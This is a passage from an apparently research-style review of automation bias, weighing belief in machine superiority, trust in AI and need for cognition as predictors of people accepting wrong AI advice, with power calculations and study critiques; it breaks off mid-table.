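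*Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) came closest to measuring errors because its 233 participants read a tweet whose claim was either accurate or inaccurate. The tweet was attributed to a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly rated the information as more accurate and the source as more credible. The type of source made no significant difference in the full sample. In an unplanned analysis, it mattered only among participants who strongly endorsed the heuristic.

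This looks more like general trust than a response to a machine cue. People who strongly believe in machine superiority may give higher ratings to everything. The overall association also doesn't show whether they were worse at recognising false claims, which would require comparing the effect of belief on accurate and inaccurate claims. Rating a tweet as accurate doesn't commit anyone to acting on it, either.

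Jung and colleagues suggest that the machine heuristic is coming to depend less on whether the source is a human or a machine. If so, belief would act more like a general trait, and its interaction with the source would be harder to find. Their experiment can't show a change over time, though, and a single tweet may be too little for the source to matter.

### An experiment with two labels

No study found so far relates machine heuristic scores, from the 2024 scale or any other questionnaire, to accepting wrong advice. The review of AI in medicine found 11 studies that measured users' attitudes beforehand, but none that tested whether those attitudes affected performance. It does report that people with negative attitudes were less likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, which could mean fewer errors, more rejections of good advice, or both.

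Researchers could fill the gap by adding a belief scale to existing designs. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports experiments in which people chose job applicants with advice that varied in source (AI or human) and correctness. The accuracy of the advice strongly affected performance, but there was little evidence that people generally preferred either source. Believers in machine superiority could still favour the AI and sceptics the human, with their preferences largely cancelling out in the average.

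In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants made a visual judgement, received advice from another person or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. The advice contradicted them on 36% of trials, and they switched on about 30% of those, or only about 11 of every 100 trials. They switched more often when their first answer was wrong, so many of the switches must have been improvements. A study of commission errors should give wrong advice on cases that most people get right by themselves.

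In the experiment, participants would complete the seven-item scale and a scale of propensity to trust technology a week in advance. They then judge cases with known answers, and after each first answer they see advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The wording and accuracy of the advice are the same under both labels. Participants get no feedback, because it might weaken some participants' belief in machine superiority partway through. The experimenter counts switches from a correct first answer to wrong advice, which is how *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance, and records how often people accept correct advice.

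The two labels would help to distinguish these explanations:

| Effect of belief on errors with the AI label | Effect with the human label | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More errors | None | The machine heuristic |
| More errors | Equally more errors | General readiness to take advice |
| More errors | Fewer errors | High opinion of machines and low opinion of people |
| None | None | Belief doesn't matter here, or the study was too small |

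The last row is a real risk because interactions are hard to detect. Suppose belief correlates .30 with errors under the AI label and zero under the human label. With 80 people per label, as in an even split of Sundar and Kim's sample, the chance of detecting the difference is about 48%. An 80% chance requires about 335 people in total, or about 770 if the correlation under the AI label is .20. An experimenter who only wants to predict errors under the AI label can drop the human label and needs about 195 people to detect a correlation of .20.

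## Estimating the effect and what its size means in practice

The measured correlation between belief scores and errors can be too high, too low or have the wrong sign, depending on when people answer the questionnaire, how many times each person receives wrong advice, and how many people take part. A small study can easily miss a fairly strong relationship. Even a true correlation of .20 would be too weak to identify who will make the most errors.

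### When people answer the questionnaire

People revise their opinion of an aid as they use it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people completed 40 memory trials with an automated aid and rated their trust in it after each trial. When the aid failed, trust fell further if the person also got the answer wrong. A questionnaire given after a task therefore partly measures how the task went, including the errors the experimenter wants to predict.

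The direction of this bias depends on feedback. People who learn that wrong advice misled them will probably lower their ratings, so those who made the most errors may report the least trust. Without feedback, the bias is probably in the opposite direction, as it may have been among Skitka's students.

Suppose that belief before the task correlates .20 with errors, and that each standard deviation of errors then shifts a person's later belief score by 0.3 standard deviations. Measuring belief only after the task would give a correlation of about .45 if errors raise the score, and about −.10 if they lower it. If belief and errors were unrelated beforehand, the correlations would be .29 and −.29, respectively. Shaw and Nave collected their trust scores after the puzzles, so those scores could contain a bias of this size.

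A shift in the average score doesn't show whether the correlation between beliefs and errors has changed. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people rated a chatbot 0.28 points higher after using it than they had rated AI in general beforehand. In *Changes in Trust in Automation (TIA) after performing a visual search task*, trust fell between the start and the end. The correlation stays the same if everyone's score shifts by the same amount, and changes only if scores shift differently for people who made many errors than for people who made few.

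An experimenter can test whether making errors changes people's reported beliefs by giving the same scale before and after the task, then checking whether errors predict the later score among people with the same earlier score. A small effect does not prove that errors changed the scores, because an unreliable first score does not fully control for earlier differences in belief.

Asking beforehand has its own risk, because someone who has just answered ten questions about whether machines make mistakes may check the aid more carefully than usual. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse this trade-off for survey experiments in political science. One design they examine randomly assigns people to answer before or after the treatment. Their example is a Kenyan study of whether people who feel insecure about their land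 respond more to campaign speeches about land. The estimates were large and positive with either order, but reached statistical significance only when the researchers combined the two groups.

For a belief scale, the same design would compare the correlation between belief scores and errors in the two groups. Distinguishing a correlation of .20 from one of .45 takes about 400 people. A difference would show that the timing of the questionnaire matters, but not whether answering it early changed behaviour or doing the task first changed the answers.

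For most studies, the best choice is to give the questionnaire several days before the task. Blackwell and colleagues cite a comparison of several experiments in which results were similar whether people answered just before the treatment or in an earlier survey, which suggests that priming is often small. They also cite evidence that some priming effects last for weeks, so a delay of several days may not prevent priming. A delay can also lose participants. Most of the people who took Beck's survey did not take part in the task a week later.

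Trust ratings made during a task can predict errors well, but they differ from beliefs held before the task. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors diagnose 30 patients with advice from a simulated AI. After each case, the doctors learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. On the next case, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. The ratings came before the errors they predicted, but they already reflected the doctor's experience with that AI, and an employer choosing staff would not have that information. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies in which propensity to trust, measured as a personality trait, did not predict reliance.

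### Too few errors per person

Unreliable scores lower the observed correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by √(scale reliability × error-score reliability), the formula given earlier. If the true correlation is .35, the scale's reliability is .60 and the error score's is .50, the observed correlation should be about .19. Belief would then appear to account for less than 4% of the variance in errors, when the true figure is about 12%.

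Researchers can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root, here .55. This widens the margin of error by the same factor, so the correction can't make an inconclusive study conclusive. With 215 people, an observed correlation of .19 has a 95% confidence interval of about .06 to .32, and the corrected estimate of .35 has an interval of about .11 to .58.

The right correction depends on the purpose. Someone testing a theory wants to know how the belief itself relates to the tendency to err, so they should correct for unreliability in both the questionnaire and error scores. An employer has to use the questionnaire scores as they are but cares about errors over years of work, not in one short test, so they should correct only for unreliability in the error scores. This gives a correlation of .27.

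If people complete the scale a week before the task, retest reliability is the right figure to use, not Cronbach's alpha.

Most of the unreliability in these studies probably comes from the error score. Whether someone catches one wrong answer depends partly on whether they happened to know the topic or were paying attention at that moment. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a score based on several such trials:

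reliability with k trials = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the average correlation, across people, between errors on one wrong-advice trial and errors on another. The table assumes r₁ is .15. The last two columns keep the true correlation of .35 and the scale reliability of .60, and show how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the result.

| Wrong-advice trials per person | Reliability of the error score | Expected correlation with belief | People needed |
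|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .15 | .11 | 710 |
| 3 | .35 | .16 | 307 |
| 6 | .51 | .19 | 206 |
| 10 | .64 | .22 | 166 |
| 20 | .78 | .24 | 135 |

Going from one trial per person to three reduces the required sample by about 400 people, while going from ten to 20 reduces it by about 30. On the same assumption, the two usable trials per person in Kokje's face-matching study would give a reliability of .26, and the four wrong values in Beck's task would give .41. The true r₁ will differ between tasks, so researchers should calculate it from their own data.

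Adding wrong-advice trials also makes the session longer. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, ten wrong trials require 100 trials. An experimenter can shorten the session by making the aid wrong more often, but participants may then notice and stop trusting it. The formula only works if the extra trials measure the same tendency as the first ones, and they no longer do once people start treating the aid differently. Splitting the trials over two sessions is probably safer.

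### What a null result in a small study means

The number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, using the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

people needed = (2.80 / f)² + 3, where f = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

Reliably detecting a correlation of .19 takes about 215 people, and detecting one of .10 takes about 783. The experiment with the reworded propensity scale had 55 people, enough to reliably detect only correlations of about .37 or more. If the true correlation is .19, a study of that size has a 28% chance of detecting it, so most such studies would miss it.

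The few studies that did find the effect would overestimate it. A correlation in the expected direction would have to be about .27 or more to be significant, which is at least 40% larger than a true .19. If journals prefer significant results, the published literature will contain a handful of correlations around .30 and few of the null results that would balance them.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), seventeen military aviators completed a propensity scale, then flew four simulated trials with optional automation and rated their trust after each. Aviators with higher propensity trusted the automation more, but neither propensity nor trust predicted how much they used it. Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour.

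Such a gap may exist, but a sample of 17 people is too small to establish it. With that many people, a simple correlation would need a true value of about .63 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, and an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with true values from −.48 to .48. Recording four trials per aviator makes each person's score more reliable but doesn't increase the sample size. The study also measured how much aviators used the automation, and using it improved performance in this task, so high use was not an error.

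A null result is informative when its confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to matter. With 800 people, for example, an observed correlation of .02 has an interval from about −.05 to .09, which rules out even a correlation of .10.

### Overlapping scales and long lists of predictors

The schema, propensity and machine heuristic scales overlap, so using all three adds less than a researcher might expect.

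Suppose two belief scales each correlate .20 with errors and .70 with each other. Using both raises the correlation between predicted and actual errors only from .20 to .22. In a study of 215 people with these correlations, neither scale would significantly predict errors after adjusting for the other (p is about .21 for each), but the two together would (p is about .006). A reader who saw only the two adjusted results would wrongly conclude that belief doesn't matter, so researchers should also report the joint test and each scale's own correlation with errors.

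Testing many predictors creates the opposite problem, since some will look important by chance. With 28 unrelated predictors and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 76%.

Chung and Yang (2024) measured 28 characteristics of 130 people before a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector, and sorted the participants into three types according to how their trust changed during the task. Seven characteristics differed significantly between the types, when chance alone would produce about 1.4. So some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to know which. The strongest was high expectations, from the perfect automation schema, with p = .008. None of the seven meets the standard Bonferroni threshold of about .002 (.05 divided by 28 tests).

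This is a reason to test high expectations again in a new sample, with that single prediction stated in advance. The types describe changes in trust rather than errors, so this is not yet evidence about automation bias. Trust ratings after the task separated the three types far more clearly than any prior characteristic did, as expected, because Chung and Yang had defined the types by trust during the same task.

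### Whether trust scales work for AI

Researchers who want to know whether belief leads to errors through trust also need to measure trust in the particular aid. Many write their own questions. The most widely used established questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, published in 2000, which has 12 statements such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system". However, HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) notes that the scale's developers tested single words, then published full statements without reporting how they got from one to the other.

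Melanie McGrath and colleagues tested whether the scale works for AI in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). In four studies, about 900 people read descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan, that had served them well or badly in the past. The scale was very consistent (alpha of .94 or .95), and scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the good systems. They also produced a three-item version that performed about as well, making it practical to measure trust repeatedly during a task.

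So the scale measures something sensible when people think about AI. The study did not test whether it measures the same thing as it does for an alarm or an autopilot. That would require having people rate both kinds of system and checking that each item relates to overall trust in the same way for both. For example, "The system is deceptive" may be natural to ask about a chatbot but odd to ask about a smoke detector. Until someone runs this test, it is risky to compare average trust in AI with average trust in older automation. A correlation within a single study of AI is less affected by this problem.

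The evidence on prediction is also limited to intentions. Agreement with "I can trust the system" correlated at .81 to .92 with participants' intention to follow or use the AI they had just read about. Correlations this high suggest the two questions measure almost the same thing. McGrath and colleagues recommend further tests against actual behaviour.

Their most useful finding for a test of belief is that propensity to trust machines, which participants reported before reading the description, correlated less with trust in the AI when it had performed badly than when it had performed well. This was true in every comparison. The correlations were between .41 and .73 when the AI had performed well. When it had performed badly, they were between −.09 and .15 in the first study, but in a later one they were .47 with the full scale and .31 with the short version. General disposition apparently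 matters less once people know that a system has performed badly, though it may still matter. The pattern was less consistent when the descriptions varied the AI's honesty instead of its performance, and each correlation comes from only about 45 people.

Researchers disagree about how to score the scale. Five of its items express distrust, and the original developers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,485 people who watched videos of reliable and unreliable chatbots and self-driving cars. A model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted much better than a one-factor model, and Scharowski's team advises against using a single total score. Two factors also fitted McGrath's data better, but her team still averaged all 12 items because the items were highly consistent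 with one another.

The case for scoring trust and distrust separately looks slightly stronger than the correlation of −.70 reported by Scharowski and colleagues suggests. That figure pools ratings of very good and very bad systems, which makes the correlation more negative. Their published group averages imply a correlation of only about −.46 among people rating the same video. Both teams acknowledge that trust and distrust could separate because of negative wording. Reporting both scores takes no extra effort and would show whether distrust protects people from errors better than a mere lack of trust does.

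### Flagging strong believers

Suppose a company with 400 reviewers finds that belief in machine superiority correlates .20 with commission errors, and flags the quarter with the highest belief scores. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the result would be:

| | Among the 100 most error-prone | Not among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 67 | 233 | 300 |

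With a correlation of .20, about a third of the flagged reviewers belong to the most error-prone quarter, compared with 25% if the company had picked people at random. The other two-thirds are wrongly flagged, and the company also misses two-thirds of the most error-prone quarter. The share correctly flagged would be 29% with a correlation of .10 and 40% with .35. Correcting the .20 correlation for an error score reliability of .50 raises the share from about a third to about 37%.

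The effect on errors is also small. If reviewers accept 40% of wrong suggestions on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the flagged group would accept about 45% and everyone else about 38%. Removing all 100 flagged people from reviewing would lower the overall rate by less than two percentage points.

Even that gain might not be worthwhile, because the remaining reviewers may also reject more correct suggestions. Suppose belief also correlates .20 with accepting correct suggestions, and people's rates of accepting correct suggestions vary half as much as their rates of accepting wrong ones. For every 1,000 suggestions from an AI that is right 90% of the time, removing the flagged group would prevent fewer than two acceptances of wrong suggestions and cause nearly eight rejections of correct ones. The company would benefit only if accepting a wrong suggestion did at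 least 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

Studies have observed this downside of scepticism. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. In Chung and Yang's experiment, the most sceptical type checked the detector's advice more often, but detected threats no better than the others and scored lower overall. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires for users of generative AI, likewise concludes that a high or low trust score alone can't show that someone has good judgement. It argues that good judgement depends on whether trust changes with evidence and whether people's actions suit the risk.

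A company selecting reviewers would do better to test them on the job itself, with planted errors mixed in among correct suggestions. Under the assumptions used earlier, a score based on ten planted errors would correlate about .80 with a person's long-run tendency to accept wrong advice, and about two-thirds of the people it flagged would belong to the most error-prone quarter. The test would also measure how much good advice each person rejects, and it would be harder to fake than a questionnaire on which the desirable answers are easy to guess.

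A belief scale could still help decide whose work to audit first. Auditing the quarter of reviewers flagged by the scale would find about a third more of the most error-prone reviewers than auditing the same number at random, and wrongly flagging a reviewer would do them little harm.

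## Need for cognition as a competing predictor

Need for cognition is an alternative to belief in machine superiority because some people may follow wrong advice simply to avoid the effort of checking it. Its record as a predictor is mixed. In the study that introduced the trait to research on AI advice, high scorers copied more wrong answers than low scorers. Later studies have mostly found no clear difference, or a small advantage for high scorers.

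### The scale and its short forms

John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the 34-item Need for Cognition Scale in 1982, and an 18-item version followed in 1984. People rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. Some items are reversed, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun". No item mentions machines, so any link between the scale and automation bias can't come from wording shared with a trust questionnaire.

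Studies of AI advice have used much shorter versions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used the four items from the 1984 version that best reflected the underlying trait. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used a six-item version from 2020. Jones and colleagues used three items from a longer questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, used five items about programming. One of these, about working out solutions before asking for help, comes close to measuring reliance itself.

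| Study | People | Items | When asked | How scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 | 4 | Between two blocks of the task | Median split |
| Cau and Spano | 288 | 6 | Before the task | Median split |
| Pitts and colleagues | 50 | 5 | Before the task | Full range |
| Jones and colleagues | 671 | 3 | After the task | Full range |

A median split divides participants into a high half and a low half, so it treats someone just above the middle the same as the participant with the highest need for cognition. With normally distributed scores, it lowers a correlation by about 20%, which reduces statistical power as much as losing more than a third of the participants. The dividing line also depends on who took part, so the same score could count as high in one study and low in another.

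### Why effort could matter

Buçinca and colleagues start from the theory that people have two ways of thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. They argue that most people will not make the effort to study each of an AI's explanations and reject its advice when the reasoning is faulty, though designers of AI tools often assume they will. Instead, users form a general impression of how competent the AI is and use that to decide whether to follow its advice. An explanation may even make the AI seem more competent to users who haven't read it closely.

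Effort and belief can therefore interact. A person who doesn't examine the advice may well rely on a belief that machines are accurate. Earlier research summarised by Buçinca and colleagues found that people with low need for cognition rely more on surface cues, such as the authority of a source. The label "AI" could be one of those cues, in which case the machine heuristic should matter most among low scorers.

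The two explanations imply different ways to reduce errors. If effort is the problem, making advice easier to check or reject should help even people who think highly of machines. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong values when they had to type in corrections, which gives this some support, although a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference.

### Making people think first

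Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment looked at pictures of meals. They chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing a different ingredient.

Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of how confident it was. The remaining designs were "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick decisions:

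- In one, participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- In another, they gave their own answer first and could then change it.
- In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

Each participant worked with two designs and saw three wrong suggestions in each block. When choosing the ingredient to remove, people shown suggestions immediately followed 64% of the wrong ones and chose the right ingredient on these questions 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, they followed 48% and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

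They then compared people with high and low need for cognition. The table shows what each group did when the AI named the wrong ingredient. Rows don't always add up to 100% because the published figures are separate estimates.

| Group and design | Copied the AI | Made a different error | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers, immediate suggestion | 77% | 16% | 8% |
| Low scorers, immediate suggestion | 50% | 38% | 9% |
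| High scorers, forcing designs | 57% | 15% | 29% |
| Low scorers, forcing designs | 37% | 39% | 26% |

People with high need for cognition copied the AI's mistakes more often than low scorers did, with both immediate suggestions and forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this gap, but their standard errors suggest it is unlikely to be due to chance (p is roughly .001 for immediate suggestions and .01 for the forcing designs). Later papers have missed it. Pitts and colleagues, for example, cite the experiment as evidence that people with high need for cognition over-rely less.

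However, low scorers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They chose correctly about as often as high scorers and made more errors of their own. Careless answering could explain this pattern. Suppose low scorers behaved exactly like high scorers on 60% of questions and picked at random from ten ingredients on the rest. When the AI's immediate suggestion was wrong, they would copy it 50% of the time, make a different error 42% of the time and choose correctly 9% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues report that high scorers' accuracy was 67% over all questions, whether or not the AI was right. Low scorers' accuracy would then be 44%, which matches the reported figure.

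Other explanations are possible, such as low scorers knowing less about food. With ten options, though, even random clicking produces very little copying.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that the forcing designs benefited high scorers more. When the AI was wrong, these designs raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which was not statistically significant. The paper reports no direct test of whether the two improvements differ. A rough calculation from the published figures gives p of about .2 for that difference, and about .5 for the equivalent difference in copying the wrong ingredient. The forcing designs may well help high scorers more, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

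### Later studies of advice and explanations

According to Cau and Spano's literature review, later results are mixed. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that people with high need for cognition learned more from explanations shown without a recommendation, so the trait can matter without a forcing design. In a maze task, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that the trait changed how explanations affected over-reliance, possibly because the hard mazes were too hard for everyone. Two 2024 papers by Buçinca and colleagues suggest that need for cognition does not always predict accuracy, learning or reliance.

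In the pilot study by Pitts and colleagues, 50 students solved 14 Python problems with advice from a chatbot, which was wrong on six. Need for cognition correlated .37 with appropriate reliance, the share of all advice that students handled correctly, and −.31 with rejecting good advice. Neither need for cognition nor general trust in AI, both reported beforehand, correlated significantly with accepting bad advice. The study had only about a 56% chance of detecting a true correlation of .30, so a link is still possible. The results suggest that enjoying thinking might help people recognise good advice as well as bad.

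In Cau and Spano's own study, participants decided whether to approve eight loan applications, each described by 11 attributes. One group worked without AI. The other five saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy, and four of those groups also saw an explanation. Participants did eight practice cases with feedback, then the eight main cases without it. The AI was wrong on three of the main cases.

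Among the 192 people who saw explanations, high and low scorers did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .78). The journal version, published online in December 2025, reports the same result. The 95% confidence interval puts high scorers' odds of a correct decision at between about 0.85 and 1.25 times those of low scorers. If low scorers got 50% right, high scorers would have got between 46% and 56% right, so the result rules out a gap as large as the one in the meal experiment.

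The result is weaker evidence about commission errors, because Cau and Spano compared the groups on all eight cases together. If high scorers had rejected 10 percentage points more of the three wrong predictions and six points more of the five correct ones, their overall accuracy would have matched that of low scorers. Comparing the groups on only the three wrong predictions would show whether they differed in commission errors, and the data for this already exist.

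The task also gave careful thinkers little basis for judging the AI's predictions. Averaged over the cases, participants with AI followed 77% of its wrong predictions and 69% of its correct ones, so they could not tell which were wrong. Most had no experience judging loans. Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition may stop predicting behaviour as tasks become more complex. A simpler possibility is that enjoying thinking helps only when people can reach the right answer by thinking.

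### Explanations that persuade careful readers

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) examines over-reliance directly. It combines data from the loan study and a similar study on job applicants, with a reported total of 242 people. Some participants had seen a local explanation, which showed how much each attribute counted in that case, and others had seen a summary of the rules the model generally followed.

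When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, low scorers copied it less with a local explanation than with a summary of rules, while high scorers copied it more (p = .041 for the difference between these effects). Cau and Spano suggest that local explanations gave low scorers something concrete to check, whereas high scorers thought about the explanation and persuaded themselves to accept it.

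The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is fragile:

- The result comes from only 133 decisions. In the loan study, only one of the three wrong predictions had low confidence, so that part of the result depends on a single application.
- The paper describes the grouping in three ways: a median split, the "tails" of the distribution and a standardised score. These could give different results.
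- The text says that between 11% and 28% of decisions copied the AI, but the coefficients in the table imply 62% to 81%. The table is more believable, because 72% of participants with AI in the original loan study copied that one prediction.
- The paper counts 146 people from the loan study, although the two relevant groups should have contained only about 96.

Averaged over the two types of explanation, the coefficients imply almost no difference in copying between people with high and low need for cognition scores. Cau and Spano also report that in the full job applicant study, where people could ask for explanations, need for cognition was associated with greater confidence but did not reduce over-reliance.

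### Resisting a chatbot's arguments

Jones and colleagues provide the largest of these samples, and their results favour high scorers. When the assistant disagreed with a participant's initial unaided answer in their first three experiments, each standard deviation increase in need for cognition was associated with a 3.9 percentage point lower chance of being persuaded. For example, if an average person is persuaded 60% of the time, someone one standard deviation above average might be persuaded 56% of the time.

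The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.6 points. After correction for testing all ten subscales in the questionnaire, the result for need for cognition narrowly missed significance (p = .054). High scorers' confidence also moved less towards the assistant's answer, and that result remained significant after the correction (p = .009). The link is probably real, but it is small, equivalent to an odds ratio of roughly 0.8 to 0.85 per standard deviation. This is much weaker than the 0.46 that Shaw and Nave found for adopting wrong answers.

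Need for cognition may look like a weak predictor partly because three items can't measure a broad trait very reliably. If the subscale's reliability were .60, a one-standard-deviation increase in the trait itself would be associated with about five points less persuasion, instead of 3.9.

The wording of the items could instead exaggerate the link. Agreeing with any of the three indicates low need for cognition, as in "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much". People who tend to agree with whatever they read would score low on the trait and might also agree with the assistant. This can't easily explain the whole result, because agreement also counts as susceptibility on several other subscales, and most of those showed no clear link with persuasion. Participants also answered after the conversations, so being persuaded may have affected how they described themselves.

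The result also pools true and false advice. Jones and colleagues controlled for whether the assistant was right but did not report whether need for cognition helped people resist false claims more than true ones. High scorers may have rejected more advice of both kinds, as the sceptics in Beck's study did. Jones and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could test this.

Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting the assistant meant working through fluent, detailed arguments, which low scorers were less willing to do. In the loan and job studies, by contrast, high scorers supposedly accepted the AI's reasoning because they thought about it. Both explanations could be right, since Jones and colleagues' participants had already chosen an answer, while people judging loans saw the advice from the start. Need for cognition may help people defend an answer they worked out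 themselves more than it helps them doubt one they were given.

### Consulting, checking and solving

Need for cognition could reduce errors in three ways. People who enjoy thinking might consult the aid less often, check its answer more carefully when they do, or solve the problem themselves and notice that the aid's answer differs.

Each possibility needs a different measurement. To study consultation, experimenters must make the advice optional and record who asks for it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* did not find that need for cognition predicted AI use, which is some evidence against this possibility. To study checking, experimenters can record whether people open the evidence and how long they spend on it. A block of trials without advice shows who can solve the problems alone.

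The effects of consulting the aid less and accepting less of its advice can also combine. Suppose that in cases where the aid would be wrong, a low scorer consults it 80% of the time and accepts 60% of the wrong answers it gives, while a high scorer consults it 60% of the time and accepts 50%. Their commission rates on the advice they see differ by ten points. Over all these cases, the low scorer follows wrong advice 48% of the time and the high scorer 30%, a difference of 18 points.

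None of the experiments above separates the three. The forcing designs in the meal study come closest, because the button affects whether people consult the AI, and the requirement to answer first makes them attempt the problem alone. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between these designs and did not report results by need for cognition for each one.

### Enjoying thinking and being good at it

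Need for cognition measures willingness to think, not reasoning ability. People who enjoy hard problems don't always solve them correctly, but enjoyment and ability probably go together to some extent, since people tend to enjoy what they do well. A link between need for cognition and fewer errors could therefore come from ability rather than willingness to think.

Jones and colleagues asked participants how much they had studied physics, logic and probability. Those who had studied more gave more accurate first answers but were no better at resisting the assistant. This suggests that need for cognition was not just a proxy for knowledge. However, years of study are not a test of reasoning, and people may misjudge their own expertise. Pitts and colleagues found that self-rated programming knowledge and need for cognition each had a correlation of .37 with appropriate reliance. They report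 no analysis that includes both, so either one could account for the other's correlation.

An experimenter can separate need for cognition from ability by giving participants a reasoning test or using their scores from an unaided block. Suppose commission errors correlate −.20 with need for cognition and −.40 with ability, and the two predictors correlate .30 with each other. Among people of equal ability, the correlation between need for cognition and commission errors would be only about −.09.

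An unreliable test of ability would hide this. If its reliability were .50, the adjusted correlation would be about −.15, and need for cognition would seem to matter more than it does. The ability test should therefore be at least as reliable as the need for cognition scale. A handful of unaided questions is unlikely to be that reliable.

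## Belief and need for cognition compared in the same people

In the largest experiments to measure both trust in AI and need for cognition, trust was the stronger predictor of who adopted a chatbot's wrong answers. But trust is only a stand-in for belief in machine superiority. No study found so far has compared that belief with need for cognition in the same people and counted their errors.

### What a fair comparison needs

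If one study finds a correlation of .30 between errors and belief in machines, and another finds −.16 between errors and need for cognition, belief doesn't necessarily matter more. The second study might have recruited students, whose need for cognition scores vary only half as much as the general public's, and that alone would shrink a correlation of −.30 to about −.16. A harder task or a less reliable questionnaire could have a similar effect.

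A fair comparison gives both questionnaires to the same people and uses them to predict the same errors. It also puts both predictors on one scale, usually standard deviations, because one point on a five-point questionnaire may not mean the same as one point on a seven-point one.

One trait predicts errors beyond another if it still helps to predict them when both are in the same analysis. With trust and need for cognition in one model, the estimate for trust shows how errors differ between people who enjoy thinking equally but trust AI to different degrees. If people who trust AI also tend to dislike effortful thinking, and the traits are analyzed separately, the estimate for each will include part of the other's effect.

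### Three experiments with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind and a right one that takes some work. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is five cents.

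Participants could consult ChatGPT beside each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The three experiments differed in what else varied:

| Study | People | What else varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 359, in a laboratory | Access to the chatbot or none |
| 2 | 485, in a laboratory or online | A 30-second limit per puzzle or no limit |
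| 3 | 450, online | Payment for correct answers plus feedback, or neither |

A small online repeat of Study 1 brings the total to 1,372 participants. After the puzzles, they answered three questions on trust in AI, adapted from the Trust in Automation Scale, and five on need for cognition. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles where they could. When its answer was wrong, they adopted it 73.2% of the time, corrected it 19.7% of the time and gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time. The main analysis of traits compares adopting the wrong answer with correcting it:

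| Trait | Odds ratio per standard deviation (95% confidence interval) | The same ratio, turned to show more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 4.36 (2.95 to 6.46) | 4.36 for higher trust |
| Need for cognition | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64) | 2.17 for lower need for cognition |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) | 2.70 for lower intelligence |

Effects with ratios below 1 look smaller than they are, so the last column divides 1 by those ratios. Trust still has the largest effect. A rough test from the published intervals suggests that its larger effect compared with need for cognition is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ .01), but the difference from fluid intelligence might be (p ≈ .07).

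Shaw and Nave do not make clear whether they put all three traits in the same model, but this probably matters little. In Study 1, the correlations between the traits ranged only from −.19 to .18. If trust and need for cognition correlated −.19 and the published ratios come from separate analyses, putting both traits in one model would change the ratio for trust from 4.36 to about 4.0 and the ratio for need for cognition from 0.46 to about 0.6. Each trait would still help predict the outcome after accounting for the other.

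### Consulting the chatbot and following it

A person has to consult the chatbot before following it, and Study 1 gives separate odds ratios for the two steps:

| Trait | Consulting the chatbot | Following its wrong answers once consulted |
|---|---|---|
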